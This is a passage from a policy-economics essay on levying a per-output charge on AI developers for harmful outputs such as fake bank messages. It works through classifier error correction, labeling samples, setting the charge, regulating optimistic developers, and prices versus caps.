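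The definition would still cover some innocent requests. Companies send fake phishing messages to train their own staff, and a levy could exempt those that register with the developer. The developer would be wrongly charged $1 for a novelist's scam letter. The definition would also miss the many frauds that involve no such message. A false investment tip or a months-long romance scam would not be charged, although either can cost a victim far more than a fake bank notice.

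Sexual images of real people come second, and they would qualify if legislators were willing to treat a charge as part of the penalty for breaking a ban. Suppose the levy on the hypothetical developer covers only messages that impersonate a real organization to get money or passwords. Its 2 million harmful outputs a month are then all of one kind, and the $1 of damage is an average over many messages that fool nobody and a few that fool someone.

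## Counting harmful outputs with an imperfect classifier

A levy limited to messages that impersonate a real organization still requires someone to count those messages. The hypothetical developer produces a billion outputs each month, about a million of which are such messages. Its classifier flags 90% of the harmful outputs and 0.1% of the harmless ones. The number of flagged outputs is a starting point, but whether it makes a sensible tax base depends on what the developer does with them after flagging.

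### Blocked and delivered outputs

In the examples so far, the classifier only counted harmful outputs, so all one million fake messages reached users and did $1 million of damage. But developers also use classifiers to block outputs. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, and a combination of automated systems and human review that blocks harmful material.

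Suppose the invented developer blocks everything its classifier flags. It stops 900,000 fake messages, and the other 100,000 reach users because the classifier labeled them harmless. By the classifier's count, the developer has delivered no harmful outputs. Rerunning the classifier on the delivered outputs would only produce the same scores. A levy on delivered harmful outputs therefore needs a second method that can detect what the classifier missed.

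Charging for every flagged output, blocked or not, avoids the false zero but taxes harm that the developer prevented. If a thief asked for the same message five times and the filter blocked it each time, the developer would owe $5 for a scam that never happened. It would owe the same amount if it delivered the flagged outputs, so the levy would give it no reason to block them.

| What the developer blocks | Harmful outputs delivered | All flags | Flags on delivered outputs |
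| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1,000,000 | 1,899,000 | 1,899,000 |
| Only the highest scores (say 500,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless outputs) | 500,000 | 1,899,000 | 1,349,000 |
| Everything flagged | 100,000 | 1,899,000 | 0 |

The middle row is probably the most realistic. More than half of its flags are mistakes, so blocking every flagged output would turn away 999,000 legitimate requests a month to stop 900,000 scams. A developer that wants to keep its customers may block only the outputs it is surest are scams and record the rest.

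Some flags lead to human review instead of a block. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* explains that when users express an intent to harm others, OpenAI flags the conversation for reviewers, who can contact the police. About a dozen employees discussed one user who had described gun violence over several days in June 2025. Management decided against alerting the police, and months later she became the prime suspect in a school shooting. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a handful of reviewers who have millions of messages to review and are falling behind. A review can end with the user losing access to the service, as OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes, but the model has already responded by then.

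Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, already measures policy-violating content with a model that plays no part in deciding what to remove. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that went to content that broke a given policy. Each day it draws a random sample of what users saw, and a language model labels it. The removal models' scores make some items likelier to be sampled, but they never serve as labels. Content that nobody viewed doesn't count, so the estimate measures harm that reached users.

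### Correcting the number of flags

A developer that blocks nothing presents a simpler problem. Only 47% of its classifier's 1,899,000 flags are correct, but an official who sees just that total can still recover the true million, provided that the official knows both error rates. The method comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for screening tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the two sources of positive results, which here are correct flags and false alarms:

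flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The numerator removes the flags that would appear even if no output were harmful. Dividing by the denominator scales up the remainder to account for harmful outputs the classifier missed. The invented developer's flag rate is 0.1899%, so the numerator is 0.0899% and the denominator is 89.9%. The resulting prevalence is 0.1%, which gives a corrected count of 1 million harmful outputs in a billion.

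*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to language models that grade other models' answers. It shows that an uncorrected rate is too high when the thing counted is rare and too low when it is common. For the invented developer's classifier, false positives and false negatives cancel out at a prevalence of about 1%. At 0.1%, the raw flag count overstates the number of harmful outputs by 90%, matching Dobi and colleagues' calculation for the same prevalence and error rates.

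The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses, and for rare harms the false-positive rate matters most. The table shows the estimated number of harmful outputs for the same 1,899,000 flags under different error rates.

| Actual sensitivity | Actual false-positive rate | Harmful outputs | Harmful outputs the classifier missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.10% | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
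| 80% | 0.10% | 1,125,000 | 225,000 |
| 90% | 0.15% | 444,000 | 44,000 |

If the official assumes a false-positive rate of 0.1% and the true rate is 0.15%, the developer pays $1 million for $444,000 of damage. That error is only one extra false flag per 2,000 harmless outputs. A ten-point error in sensitivity changes the total by only an eighth, but it more than doubles the last column, which is the tax base if the developer blocks every flagged output. Errors in both rates therefore affect a levy on delivered outputs.

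The flag rate alone limits how high the false-positive rate can be, because false alarms can't outnumber flags. Here the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.19%, whatever the developer says. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* applied this reasoning to Slovakia's mass testing program. It treated every positive result as potentially false and used the lowest positive rate among 79 counties as a ceiling on the test's false-positive rate. A tax office could likewise use the flag rate in a type of traffic with almost no fraud, although a classifier's false-positive rate may vary more between recipes and business letters than an antigen test's does between counties.

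Correcting a count for classifier errors can give an unreliable result when the correction is based on few labels. Edwards and colleagues give a medical example from a survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. In a separate validation study, the test caught 94.1% of infections and gave a false positive to one of the 32 people without HIV. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. The corrected figure would have been 5.7% if that one person had tested negative, and below zero if a second person without HIV had tested positive.

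Negative counts also occur in AI research. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected the rates at which models recommended titles missing from a catalog, but for one catalog the estimate of the judge's specificity (one minus its false-positive rate) was based on only three labels. Three of that catalog's four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces such results with zero. That is reasonable in research, but a tax office that raises negative monthly counts to zero and leaves overestimates unchanged will overcharge on average.

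The formula also fails when the classifier reports nothing. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for their company's clients. An automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the check wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so none of the notes counted. Zhang and colleagues point out that no correction can recover the true rate from a reported rate of zero. The same problem arises when the invented developer blocks every flagged output. Its classifier then has a sensitivity and a false-positive rate of zero among delivered outputs, so the formula divides zero by zero.

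### Labeling a random sample

The error rates have to come from people, who read a sample of outputs and decide which ones are harmful. In the simplest design, they read outputs drawn at random from the whole billion, and the harmful share of the sample estimates the prevalence directly. How precise it is depends almost entirely on how many harmful outputs they find. To be within 10% of the true count 95 times in 100, they need to find about 384. At a prevalence of 0.1%, that means labeling about 384,000 outputs:

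labels needed = 1.96² × (1 − prevalence) ÷ (prevalence × 0.1²)

At a minute per output, labeling the sample would take 6,400 hours, or a month of full-time work for 40 people. Using the sample only to measure the false-positive rate, then correcting the count with the Rogan–Gladen formula, would not reduce the work. An error of 0.009 percentage points in that rate shifts the corrected count by 10%, so the labelers would need about 470,000 harmless outputs to measure it precisely enough. Dobi and colleagues make the same point about rare violations and base the size of their validation budgets on the number of harmless items.

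The labelers can do far better by sampling flagged and unflagged outputs separately. Suppose they read 1,000 of the 1,899,000 flagged outputs and 59,000 of the other 998 million. They should find about 474 harmful outputs in the flagged sample, which implies 900,000 among all the flagged outputs. In the unflagged sample they should find about six, each representing roughly 17,000 outputs, which implies another 100,000. In theory, 60,000 labels, or about 1,000 hours of reading, are enough to estimate the total to within 10% of its true value.

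Those two samples also yield both error rates. The classifier caught 900,000 of 1 million harmful outputs and flagged 999,000 of 999 million harmless ones. The labelers don't need the Rogan–Gladen formula for that month, because they have already estimated the count. It is useful in later months, when the office has new flag totals but wants to reuse the old error rates.

An expected count of six is too low for the usual margin-of-error formula, which assumes that results spread evenly around their average. If the labelers find six, the true number of missed outputs could plausibly be between 37,000 and 221,000. In about one month in 15, they would find two or fewer by chance. Moving more of the labels to the flagged outputs could lower the total to about 46,000 on paper, but the labelers would then expect to find only four missed outputs among the unflagged ones.

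This uncertainty is tolerable when the developer blocks nothing, because 900,000 of the million harmful outputs are flagged, and the estimate for flagged outputs is fairly reliable. It is much worse when the developer blocks every flagged output, because the missed outputs are then the whole tax base. The same six harmful outputs found by sampling are consistent with any bill from $37,000 to $221,000. Simple sampling would need about 3.8 million labels to estimate the number of missed harmful outputs within 10%, because only one delivered output in 10,000 is harmful. A better filter would make them rarer still and require even more labels.

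Pinterest uses a less rigid design than two separate samples. Items with more views and higher risk scores are more likely to enter its sample, and items that were more likely to be chosen then get less weight in the calculation. Compared with sampling by views alone, this raised the share of violations in the samples 6 to 11 times across three policy areas. In a simulation, it narrowed the margin of error by about 46%. Favoring risky items too strongly made the margin almost three times as wide, because a few unlikely picks with very large weights dominated the result. For the invented developer, those picks would be fake messages that the classifier scored as harmless, which a levy on delivered outputs needs to count.

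Language models have made it easier to label large samples. Pinterest's system processes over a million items a day, and its daily samples run from about 10,000 to 100,000 labels depending on the policy, enough to detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5%. But a model that labels the sample is another classifier with its own error rates, so people must check a sample of its labels. Dobi and colleagues report that larger samples don't help when the quality of the decisions is the limiting factor.

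### When the labelers are wrong or disagree

Human labelers also make mistakes, which distort the count more when harmful outputs are rare. Suppose the labelers wrongly mark one harmless output in 1,000 as harmful. Among the 59,000 unflagged outputs, they would report 59 false finds along with the six real ones. Since each find represents 17,000 outputs, the false ones would add about a million to the count and double the tax. A second and third person could catch these errors by checking only the 65 reported outputs. That check would not catch harmful outputs that the first labeler marked harmless, so someone would have to estimate how often this happens by mixing known harmful examples into the labelers' work.

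People also make more errors on hard cases. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a paper on detecting faults in industrial equipment, measured a false-positive rate of 58% among human reviewers in a blind test of the hardest recordings, but assumed only 5% to 10% for groups that were easier to tell apart. It therefore corrected each group separately. Most outputs that a fraud classifier flags are hard cases, such as real bank notices and a novelist's scam letter, while most unflagged outputs are nothing like a scam, so a single error rate for the labelers would be wrong for both groups.

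Some outputs have no agreed correct label. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists asked to judge replies to users in distress reached the same conclusion 71% to 77% of the time. Labelers would probably agree more often about messages that impersonate a bank. The correction formula can't resolve any remaining disagreement, and Lee and colleagues assume that people have already settled it by some fixed procedure.

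The choice of procedure affects the tax owed. If a lenient panel finds 47% of the flagged outputs harmful and a strict one finds 52%, their counts differ by 95,000 outputs a month, or $95,000 in tax. Pinterest checks its language model against the majority vote of three people, and in two policy areas such votes matched experts' labels better than a single trained reviewer did. A majority vote removes careless errors, but the majority may still draw the line between harmful and harmless in the wrong place, so the levy's rules would have to include worked examples of borderline messages.

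### Error rates that go out of date

The developer's error rates are measured for one classifier on one mix of outputs, and both change. Edwards and colleagues say that perhaps the largest barrier to using the correction is the lack of suitable information about sensitivity and specificity, since the rates measured on the validation data must also hold for the population being studied. The correction still works when the amount of harm changes, as long as the classifier remains equally likely to flag a given harmful or harmless output. Lee and colleagues see this as an advantage over newer methods, which can become biased when the labeled sample differs from the data under study.

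A developer that improves its model will probably break that condition. Blatant requests are the easiest to train a model to refuse, so the remaining harmful outputs are likely to be subtler and harder for the classifier to catch. Suppose there are still a million harmful outputs a month, but the classifier's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 60%. It now flags 1,599,000 outputs, and a correction based on the old rates gives an estimate of about 666,000 harmful ones. The developer's tax therefore falls by a third even though the number of harmful outputs hasn't changed.

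There is some evidence of this kind of shift in a related area, mental health. In an August 2026 evaluation, Transluce, an AI research group, simulated over 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but sometimes still struggled with less clear-cut cases, such as roleplay about suicide. A classifier tuned on the older models' failures would have learned from plenty of obvious cases and might do worse on the subtler failures that remain.

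Changes among users can also raise the count. Suppose a bank starts using the hypothetical developer's model to write genuine account alerts, and the classifier wrongly flags another 200,000 outputs a month as a result. The corrected count would rise by about 222,000, and the developer would owe about $222,000 more even though the alerts were harmless.

Reusing a classifier's error rates from one AI model to the next assumes that the classifier has the same error rates on both, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls judge invariance. This assumption sometimes holds. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge came from the same company as one of the four models it judged, and its errors shifted the measured rate by almost the same amount for that model as for the other three. But this was one narrow task, and developers update their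 models and classifiers often. Pinterest fixes the version of its labeling model where it can, still has people label a random part of the daily sample, and relabels the same items when the measured rate jumps, to check whether the labeling model caused the jump. A tax office would need similar checks at least every time the developer changed its model or classifier.

### Published error rates

The invented classifier's 90% and 0.1% are assumptions, and real figures for comparison are scarce. A levy requires both error rates on ordinary traffic, which companies tend not to publish. Pinterest keeps its absolute figures for sensitive policies confidential. OpenAI publishes scores on deliberately difficult conversations and warns in its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* that the error rates do not represent average traffic. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admits that some content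 it should have blocked got through, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity, but does not say how often this happened.

Researchers who use language models as judges are more forthcoming. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 decide whether pairs of reviewer comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model's sensitivity was 87.1% and its false-positive rate was 3.2%. Those results are good for that purpose, but on the invented developer's outputs, a classifier with the same rates would catch 871,000 scams and wrongly flag about 32 million harmless outputs.

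That comparison is somewhat unfair, since most of a chatbot's outputs are recipes, code and homework help, which no competent classifier would mistake for a message from a bank. False-positive rates on ordinary traffic should be much lower than on a test set full of borderline cases. But 164 pairs are too few to show whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.15%, and the levy depends on that difference.

For content moderation, Dobi and colleagues report the models' performance only relative to a single trained human reviewer. In one policy area, GPT-5.4's sensitivity was 8 percentage points lower than the reviewer's, Claude Opus 4.6's was 14 points lower, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points higher. Gemini's false-positive rate was also 3.3 points higher, while the other two models' rates were 2.7 points lower. In a second area, Claude's sensitivity was only 4 points lower, but its false-positive rate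 was higher than the reviewer's. Newer models may well do better, but an office that switched from one of these models to another would see the count change even if the developer had changed nothing.

Campaigners and journalists usually report a single accuracy score, which is not enough to correct a count. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose count of Grok's images gave the largest of the three totals, earlier used OpenAI's GPT-4o to search 1.1 million posts on X that contained keywords related to antisemitism. The model identified 679,584 as antisemitic. The researchers labeled 5,000 posts by hand and gave the model a score of 0.85 on F1, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity. They acknowledge that not every post in the total is antisemitic. That score could mean perfect sensitivity and 74% precision, in which case about 500,000 of the searched posts were antisemitic,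 or perfect precision and 74% sensitivity, in which case about 920,000 were.

The lowest figures come from Zhang and colleagues' ordering agent. In another batch, its automatic judge caught two of the nine recurring problems that human reviewers found. This was a small study of one company's product, so the rate is weak evidence about fraud classifiers, but the kinds of faults the judge missed are informative. It did best on faults visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, and worst on faults that appeared only when someone compared several turns of the conversation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* reports a similar difficulty with self-harm, where signs of risk can be spread over many messages. A fake bank notice is usually complete in one output, which is another reason to begin a levy with fraud.

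### What developers publish about prevalence

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of each of three kinds of distress. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, so the percentages can be converted into rough numbers of people.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
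| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts and implicit signs) | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

These figures describe what users show in conversation, not how many outputs were harmful. A user who mentions suicide may receive an excellent reply. A tax based on these figures would charge OpenAI for having distressed users, and the company could lower its bill by turning them away.

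OpenAI also reports on the replies, but only as changes. It estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had cut the rate of replies that fell short of its own standards by 65% in conversations about suicide, and by about 80% where users were emotionally reliant on the model. It did not publish the rate before or after. A 65% cut would leave 3.5% of replies about suicide falling short if the original rate was 10%, but 0.35% if it was 1%, a tenfold difference in the tax. The updated model also met OpenAI's standards in 91% of a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but the company chose those conversations because models tended to fail on them, so the 9% failure rate can't be used as the rate for all such conversations.

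OpenAI acknowledges that the figures are fragile. It compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI estimates that one in 10,000 messages shows signs of psychosis or mania. At that prevalence, a classifier as good as the invented developer's would be right about only 8% of its flags. OpenAI also warned that its estimates might change materially as its definitions and methods developed, and that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones.

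OpenAI's follow-up, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), reported more than 900 million weekly users and new methods for testing long conversations, but gave no new prevalence figures. With that many users, revising the suicide estimate by 0.01 percentage points would change the weekly count by 90,000 people.

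## Setting the charge per output

The $1 per fake message used for the invented developer is an assumption. A tax office would have to estimate this amount, then decide whether to apply it to the number of flagged messages or to the corrected count.

### What one fake bank message costs

An estimate of the damage from one message is the product of several guesses. Suppose thieves send one in five of the fake bank messages that the model writes, each to 100 people, and one recipient in 10,000 loses $500. The average damage per message is then 0.2 × 100 × 0.0001 × $500, or $1. If any one of these guesses is off by a factor of two, the charge will be too.

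The levy should also cover only the damage the model adds. If the model refuses to help a thief, he may write a clumsier message himself. If that message would have fooled one recipient in 20,000, the model's contribution is 50 cents.

The office could try to measure the $1 directly by tracing a random sample of messages to see what each one did. In this example, one message in 500 leads to a loss, so estimating the average within 10% would require tracing about 192,000 messages, about 380 of which would have led to a loss. If the same $1 average came from one message in 50,000 causing a $50,000 loss, the office would have to trace about 19 million. It would probably instead divide the losses that banks record from such scams by an estimate of how many messages caused them. That is cheaper, but the resulting average covers messages from every source.

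Figures for sexual images, the second-best candidate for a levy, show how rough such estimates can be. Gann and Cohen (2024), in *Technology-Facilitated Abuse in Intimate Partner Violence (IPV)*, used a November 2022 survey of 2,521 American adults to estimate the cost of three kinds of online abuse. One was image-based sexual abuse, which covered sharing intimate pictures without consent, threatening to share them, and sharing sexual deepfakes. Victims of that abuse alone had lost an average of $3,113 out of pocket, counting property, treatment and earnings.

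Hardly anyone lost close to that average. The typical victim lost little or nothing, and Gann and Cohen put the 90th percentile at $1,750 and the 95th at $18,482. The largest loss was $147,576. With only 132 victims in the group, that one loss accounts for roughly a third of the average if all responses were weighted equally. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from $451 to $5,775. A legislature that relied on this survey could defend a rate at either end, though the upper is about 13 times the lower.

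The out-of-pocket figure excludes future treatment, costs borne by insurers or relatives, and distress. To capture more of the harm, Gann and Cohen also asked people to choose between doing nothing and programs that would cut each crime by a quarter or a half, at a yearly cost to their household. Their answers imply that the public would pay $4,311 to prevent one incident of image abuse. But respondents offered nearly the same amount for all three crimes, so the value per incident may mostly reflect how common they were told each crime was. Gann and Cohen say they are not confident in these estimates.

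Both figures are also per victim or incident, while the levy is per output. If someone made ten pictures of the victim, dividing $3,113 by ten gives $311 each, but the first picture may have done most of the harm and the tenth very little. Governments don't necessarily have better numbers. The British *Intimate Image Abuse Impact Assessment* (2025) gives £2.39 million over ten years as its best estimate of what a proposal would cost, including prosecutions, prison places and legal aid. It lists the proposal's net benefit as exactly minus £2.39 million, so it put no money value on what victims would gain.

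### One rate for very unequal messages

When a few outputs do most of the damage, a single rate can equal the average damage per output and still lose most of the benefit the levy could bring. Suppose one in ten of the invented developer's fake messages uses personal details about its target and does $9.10 of damage, while the rest are generic and do 10 cents each. The average is still $1. Suppose also that the developer can tell the two kinds apart, and that for each kind the cost of preventing a message rises from almost nothing for the first to $2 for the last.

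| | Personalized messages left | Generic messages left | Damage to others | Cost of prevention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No levy | 200,000 | 1,800,000 | $2 million | $0 |
| $1 for every message | 100,000 | 900,000 | $1 million | $500,000 |
| $9.10 and 10 cents | 0 | 1,710,000 | $171,000 | $204,500 |

With a single rate, the developer prevents half of the personalized messages and half of the generic ones. If each kind has its own rate, the developer stops every personalized message and leaves nearly all the generic ones, which aren't worth much effort to prevent. Society then gains about $1.6 million a month instead of $0.5 million, and the developer spends less than half as much on prevention. The office would have more to measure, since each kind needs its own damage estimate and error rates. That extra work is probably worthwhile for two or three rates based on differences anyone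 can see in the text, but probably not for twenty.

### Charging for each flag

The simplest levy would charge for each flag. In the earlier case, every fake message does $1 of damage, 1 million remain, and the developer blocks nothing. About 47% of the flags are correct, so a flagged output does 47 cents of damage on average, while an unflagged one does a hundredth of a cent. The natural charge is about 47 cents per flag, plus a hundredth of a cent on every output to cover the messages the classifier missed. Together these charges raise $1 million, which equals the damage.

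Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2020), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, give a way to measure how well a charge like this works. They consider a government that can't tax harm directly and has to tax something correlated with it. The government fits a straight line that predicts each product's harm from what it can tax, and uses the line as its tax schedule. The line's R² is the share of the variation in harm that it explains. Under certain conditions, R² is also the share of the ideal tax's benefit that the imperfect tax achieves, where zero means doing no better than charging every product the same average amount.

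For the invented developer, R² is about 0.43. The expected charge is also about 43 cents higher on a harmful output than on a harmless one, because the classifier flags 90% of harmful outputs and 0.1% of harmless ones. The two numbers match whenever both the harm and the flag are yes or no. The levy loses 57% of the benefit, about 35 percentage points from charging harmful outputs too little and 22 from charging harmless outputs that the classifier flagged by mistake.

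If the developer saves only 43 cents by preventing a scam, it prevents fewer. With more scams left, a larger share of the flags is correct, so the office should raise the charge, and the developer then prevents a few more. Once the charge and the number of scams settle, around 1.5 million harmful outputs remain each month, compared with 1 million under a perfect count.

Jacobsen and colleagues state four conditions. The damage from each product must not change with the tax, and demand must be linear in price over the relevant range. The errors in the tax must be unrelated to how strongly demand for each product responds to its price, and close substitutes must not tend to have similar errors.

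Their own applications show how much the result depends on what the tax leaves out. American fuel-economy rules still rely on a laboratory test from 1978, though regulators introduced a more accurate one in 2008. The older ratings predict the newer ones with an R² above 0.97, so rules based on the old test achieve more than 95% of the possible gain, provided that regulators correct for its general tendency to overstate fuel economy. But the rules also don't account for lifetime mileage, which differs greatly among cars with the same rating. In that case R² is 0.29, and the rules achieve only a quarter to a third of the gain possible if they did account for mileage.

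The condition about price responses is the one least likely to hold for AI outputs. A developer might work hard to prevent scams but never turn away an honest customer to save 47 cents. Charging for honest outputs would then do no harm, so the office would have no reason to keep the charge low. It could charge $1.11 per flag, which makes each harmful output cost the developer $1 on average. But the developer would pay $2.1 million for $1 million of damage, because it would also be charged for false alarms.

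### Charging for the corrected count

The office can refund those false alarms by charging $1 times the corrected count:

bill = $1 × (flags − 0.001 × outputs) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001)

One more harmful output adds one to the output count and an average of 0.9 to the flag count, so the bill rises on average by (0.9 − 0.001) ÷ 0.899, or exactly $1. One more harmless output adds an average of only 0.001 flags, so the bill rises on average by (0.001 − 0.001) ÷ 0.899, or $0. In effect, the developer pays $1.11 per flag and gets back about a ninth of a cent on every output.

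| | 47 cents per flag, plus a hundredth of a cent per output | $1 times the corrected count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected cost of one more harmful output | 43 cents | $1 |
| Expected cost of one more harmless output | 0.06 cents | Nothing |
| Bill with 1 million harmful outputs | $1 million | $1 million |

The two bills are the same, but only the second gives the developer the right incentive. Random variation in the flags hardly matters at this scale, since it would move the corrected bill by less than about $2,300 in 95 months out of 100.

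An error in the office's estimates would matter more, but it would affect the developer's bill more than its incentive to prevent scams. If the office underestimates the false-positive rate, the developer overpays, but preventing a scam still saves it almost exactly $1, so the overpayment works like a small tax on volume. If the office assumes a sensitivity of 90% when the true figure is 80%, preventing a scam saves the developer 89 cents. A levy can still work with either error, as long as the error stays fixed.

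The derivation depends on averages, but a developer that runs its own classifier can see individual scores. If the classifier flags a real bank notice, the bill rises by $1.11, and the refund does not offset that particular flag. A developer that acted on each flag would therefore refuse to write the notice. If every output responded to its own charge, as in Jacobsen and colleagues' model, the corrected-count levy would do worse than a flat tenth of a cent on every output. The levy works best when the developer reduces harm by means that don't depend on the score, such as training the model to recognize requests for scams.

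The developer can also change the error rates themselves by moving the threshold, and no choice of rate fixes that.

### When developers expect less harm than regulators do

A developer may also respond too weakly because it believes its product is safe. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, ask what a government should do when developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and the government can't observe how optimistic they are.

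The model has one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer either releases an AI system to everyone or tests it on a limited group. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is. In the second period, the developer uses what it has learned to decide whether to release the system to everyone or withdraw it.

A tax equal to the actual damage works if the developer and society hold the same beliefs about that damage. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little, so it releases systems that society would hold back. Setting the tax in advance, at the regulator's estimate of the damage, avoids most of this problem in the second period. The regulator can charge nothing for a system that looks beneficial and the full sale price for one that looks harmful.

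The charge is harder to set for the first period, when developers run tests. These tests also do harm, and an optimistic developer wants a test that is too large because it overrates the chance that a profitable release will follow. The regulator could correct for this if it knew the developer's beliefs, but it can't learn them by asking, because every developer would claim to be pessimistic to pay less. With a simple tax per user, the regulator can at best set a rate that suits the average developer, which leaves most developers running tests of the wrong size.

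Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first either approves the system for full release or limits how many people can take part in a test. After seeing the test results, it approves the system or orders its withdrawal. In their model, this rule produces the best possible outcome whatever the developer believes. It also works when a company can't be made to pay more than it earns, a limit that weakens taxes on very large harms. A tax could do the same if it confiscated all of a developer's revenue for choosing the wrong test size, but that would amount to dictating the test size.

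This objection applies only partly to a levy per harmful output. The office sets the $1 charge, so the developer's decision depends on how many scams it expects, but not on how much damage it thinks each one does. Suppose a new model would earn the developer an extra $2 million a month, and the developer expects it to produce 1 million extra harmful outputs a month where the regulator expects 3 million. The developer launches the model because it expects to gain $1 million a month. If the regulator was right, the first month's bill is $3 million, which gives the developer a good reason to withdraw the model, but by then other people have lost $3 million.

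A month with unusually many harmful outputs is tolerable when the harm is fraud, but it could be a catastrophe when the outputs are instructions for attacks, where approval before release makes much more sense. The economic model also omits the main benefit of a charge per harmful output, which is to encourage developers to spend money on making their systems safer. The developer in the model can choose only how many people use its system.

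### Harms that rise steeply

The alternative to a charge is a cap on the number of harmful outputs. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, showed that the two are equivalent when the government knows all the costs and benefits, and worked out which is better when it doesn't. In terms of harmful outputs, his result is:

advantage of a charge = *v* × (*c* − *d*) ÷ (2*c*²)

Here *v* is the variance of the government's error in estimating the cost of preventing one more output, *c* is how steeply that cost rises as the developer prevents more, and *d* is how steeply the damage from one more output rises as the number of outputs grows. A charge is better than a cap when *c* is greater than *d*, and a cap is better when *d* is greater.

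Suppose the government expects the invented developer's usual costs, but prevention is equally likely to cost 50 cents more or 50 cents less per output. With a $1 charge, the developer leaves 1.5 million harmful outputs if prevention is expensive and 0.5 million if it is cheap. A cap would hold it to 1 million either way. If each output does $1 of damage regardless of how many there are, the charge does better than the cap by $125,000 a month because it lets the number of outputs vary with the cost of prevention.

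Now suppose the damage from one more scam rises from zero at 0.5 million scams to $2 at 1.5 million. This could happen if a wave of fake notices overwhelmed the banks' fraud teams or taught customers to ignore real ones. Leaving 1.5 million scams is then a costly mistake, and the cap is better by $125,000 a month. Weitzman's example of harm that rises steeply is pollution reaching the level that makes a river unfit for swimming.

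*On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* objects that this argument for caps holds only if the government must use a fixed rate. It could instead charge a rate that rises with the harm. In the example, such a rate would lead the developer to allow about 1.17 million harmful outputs when prevention is expensive and 0.83 million when it is cheap, which is better than either the cap or the flat charge. The objection is convincing for one developer. With several, the damage depends on their combined scams, so each developer's rate would have to depend on its competitors' counts.

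A footnote in Weitzman's article may matter more for AI than his formula. He notes that a price is at a serious disadvantage when output is hard to measure on a continuous scale but easy to test as pass or fail. His example is a mine that leaks pollution into nearby streams. Nobody can record how much seeps into the ground, but an inspector can easily check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. A cap on harmful outputs lacks the advantage of an equipment requirement, because it needs the same count as the levy.

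### When people read a fine as a price

Economists usually assume that a charge adds to people's existing reasons to behave well. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested this in *A Fine is a Price* at ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six centers began fining parents 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for arriving at least ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

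The six centers averaged 8 late arrivals a week each before the fine and about 16 while it was in force. When they dropped the fine after 12 weeks, the average stayed high, at about 19. Lateness did not rise at the other four centers. Gneezy and Rustichini's preferred explanation is that parents had not known what would happen if they were late too often, and had held back in case it was something serious, until they learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels.

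Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that every fine has this effect, and they expect a very large one would have kept parents on time. Other researchers later put the day-care problem to people in online surveys and found that fines reduced lateness, as the standard theory predicts. The original study also looked only at parents, and a company with a tax department may respond differently.

Some evidence suggests that organizations can react in the same way. *Does monetary punishment crowd out pro-social motivation?* studied Norwegian hospitals where patients occupied beds while waiting for places in long-term care. One hospital fined the care providers for these delays and another did not. When a change in hospital districts moved some providers from the hospital that fined them to the one that did not, their delays fell.

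AI developers are in a position somewhat like the parents'. A developer whose model writes scams doesn't know whether the result will be a lawsuit, a new law, a scandal or nothing. Suppose that, before any levy, the invented developer responded to this uncertainty by acting as if each scam cost it $1.20. At that level, 800,000 scams a month would have remained. If its managers then treated a $1 levy as the full penalty, the number would rise to 1 million.

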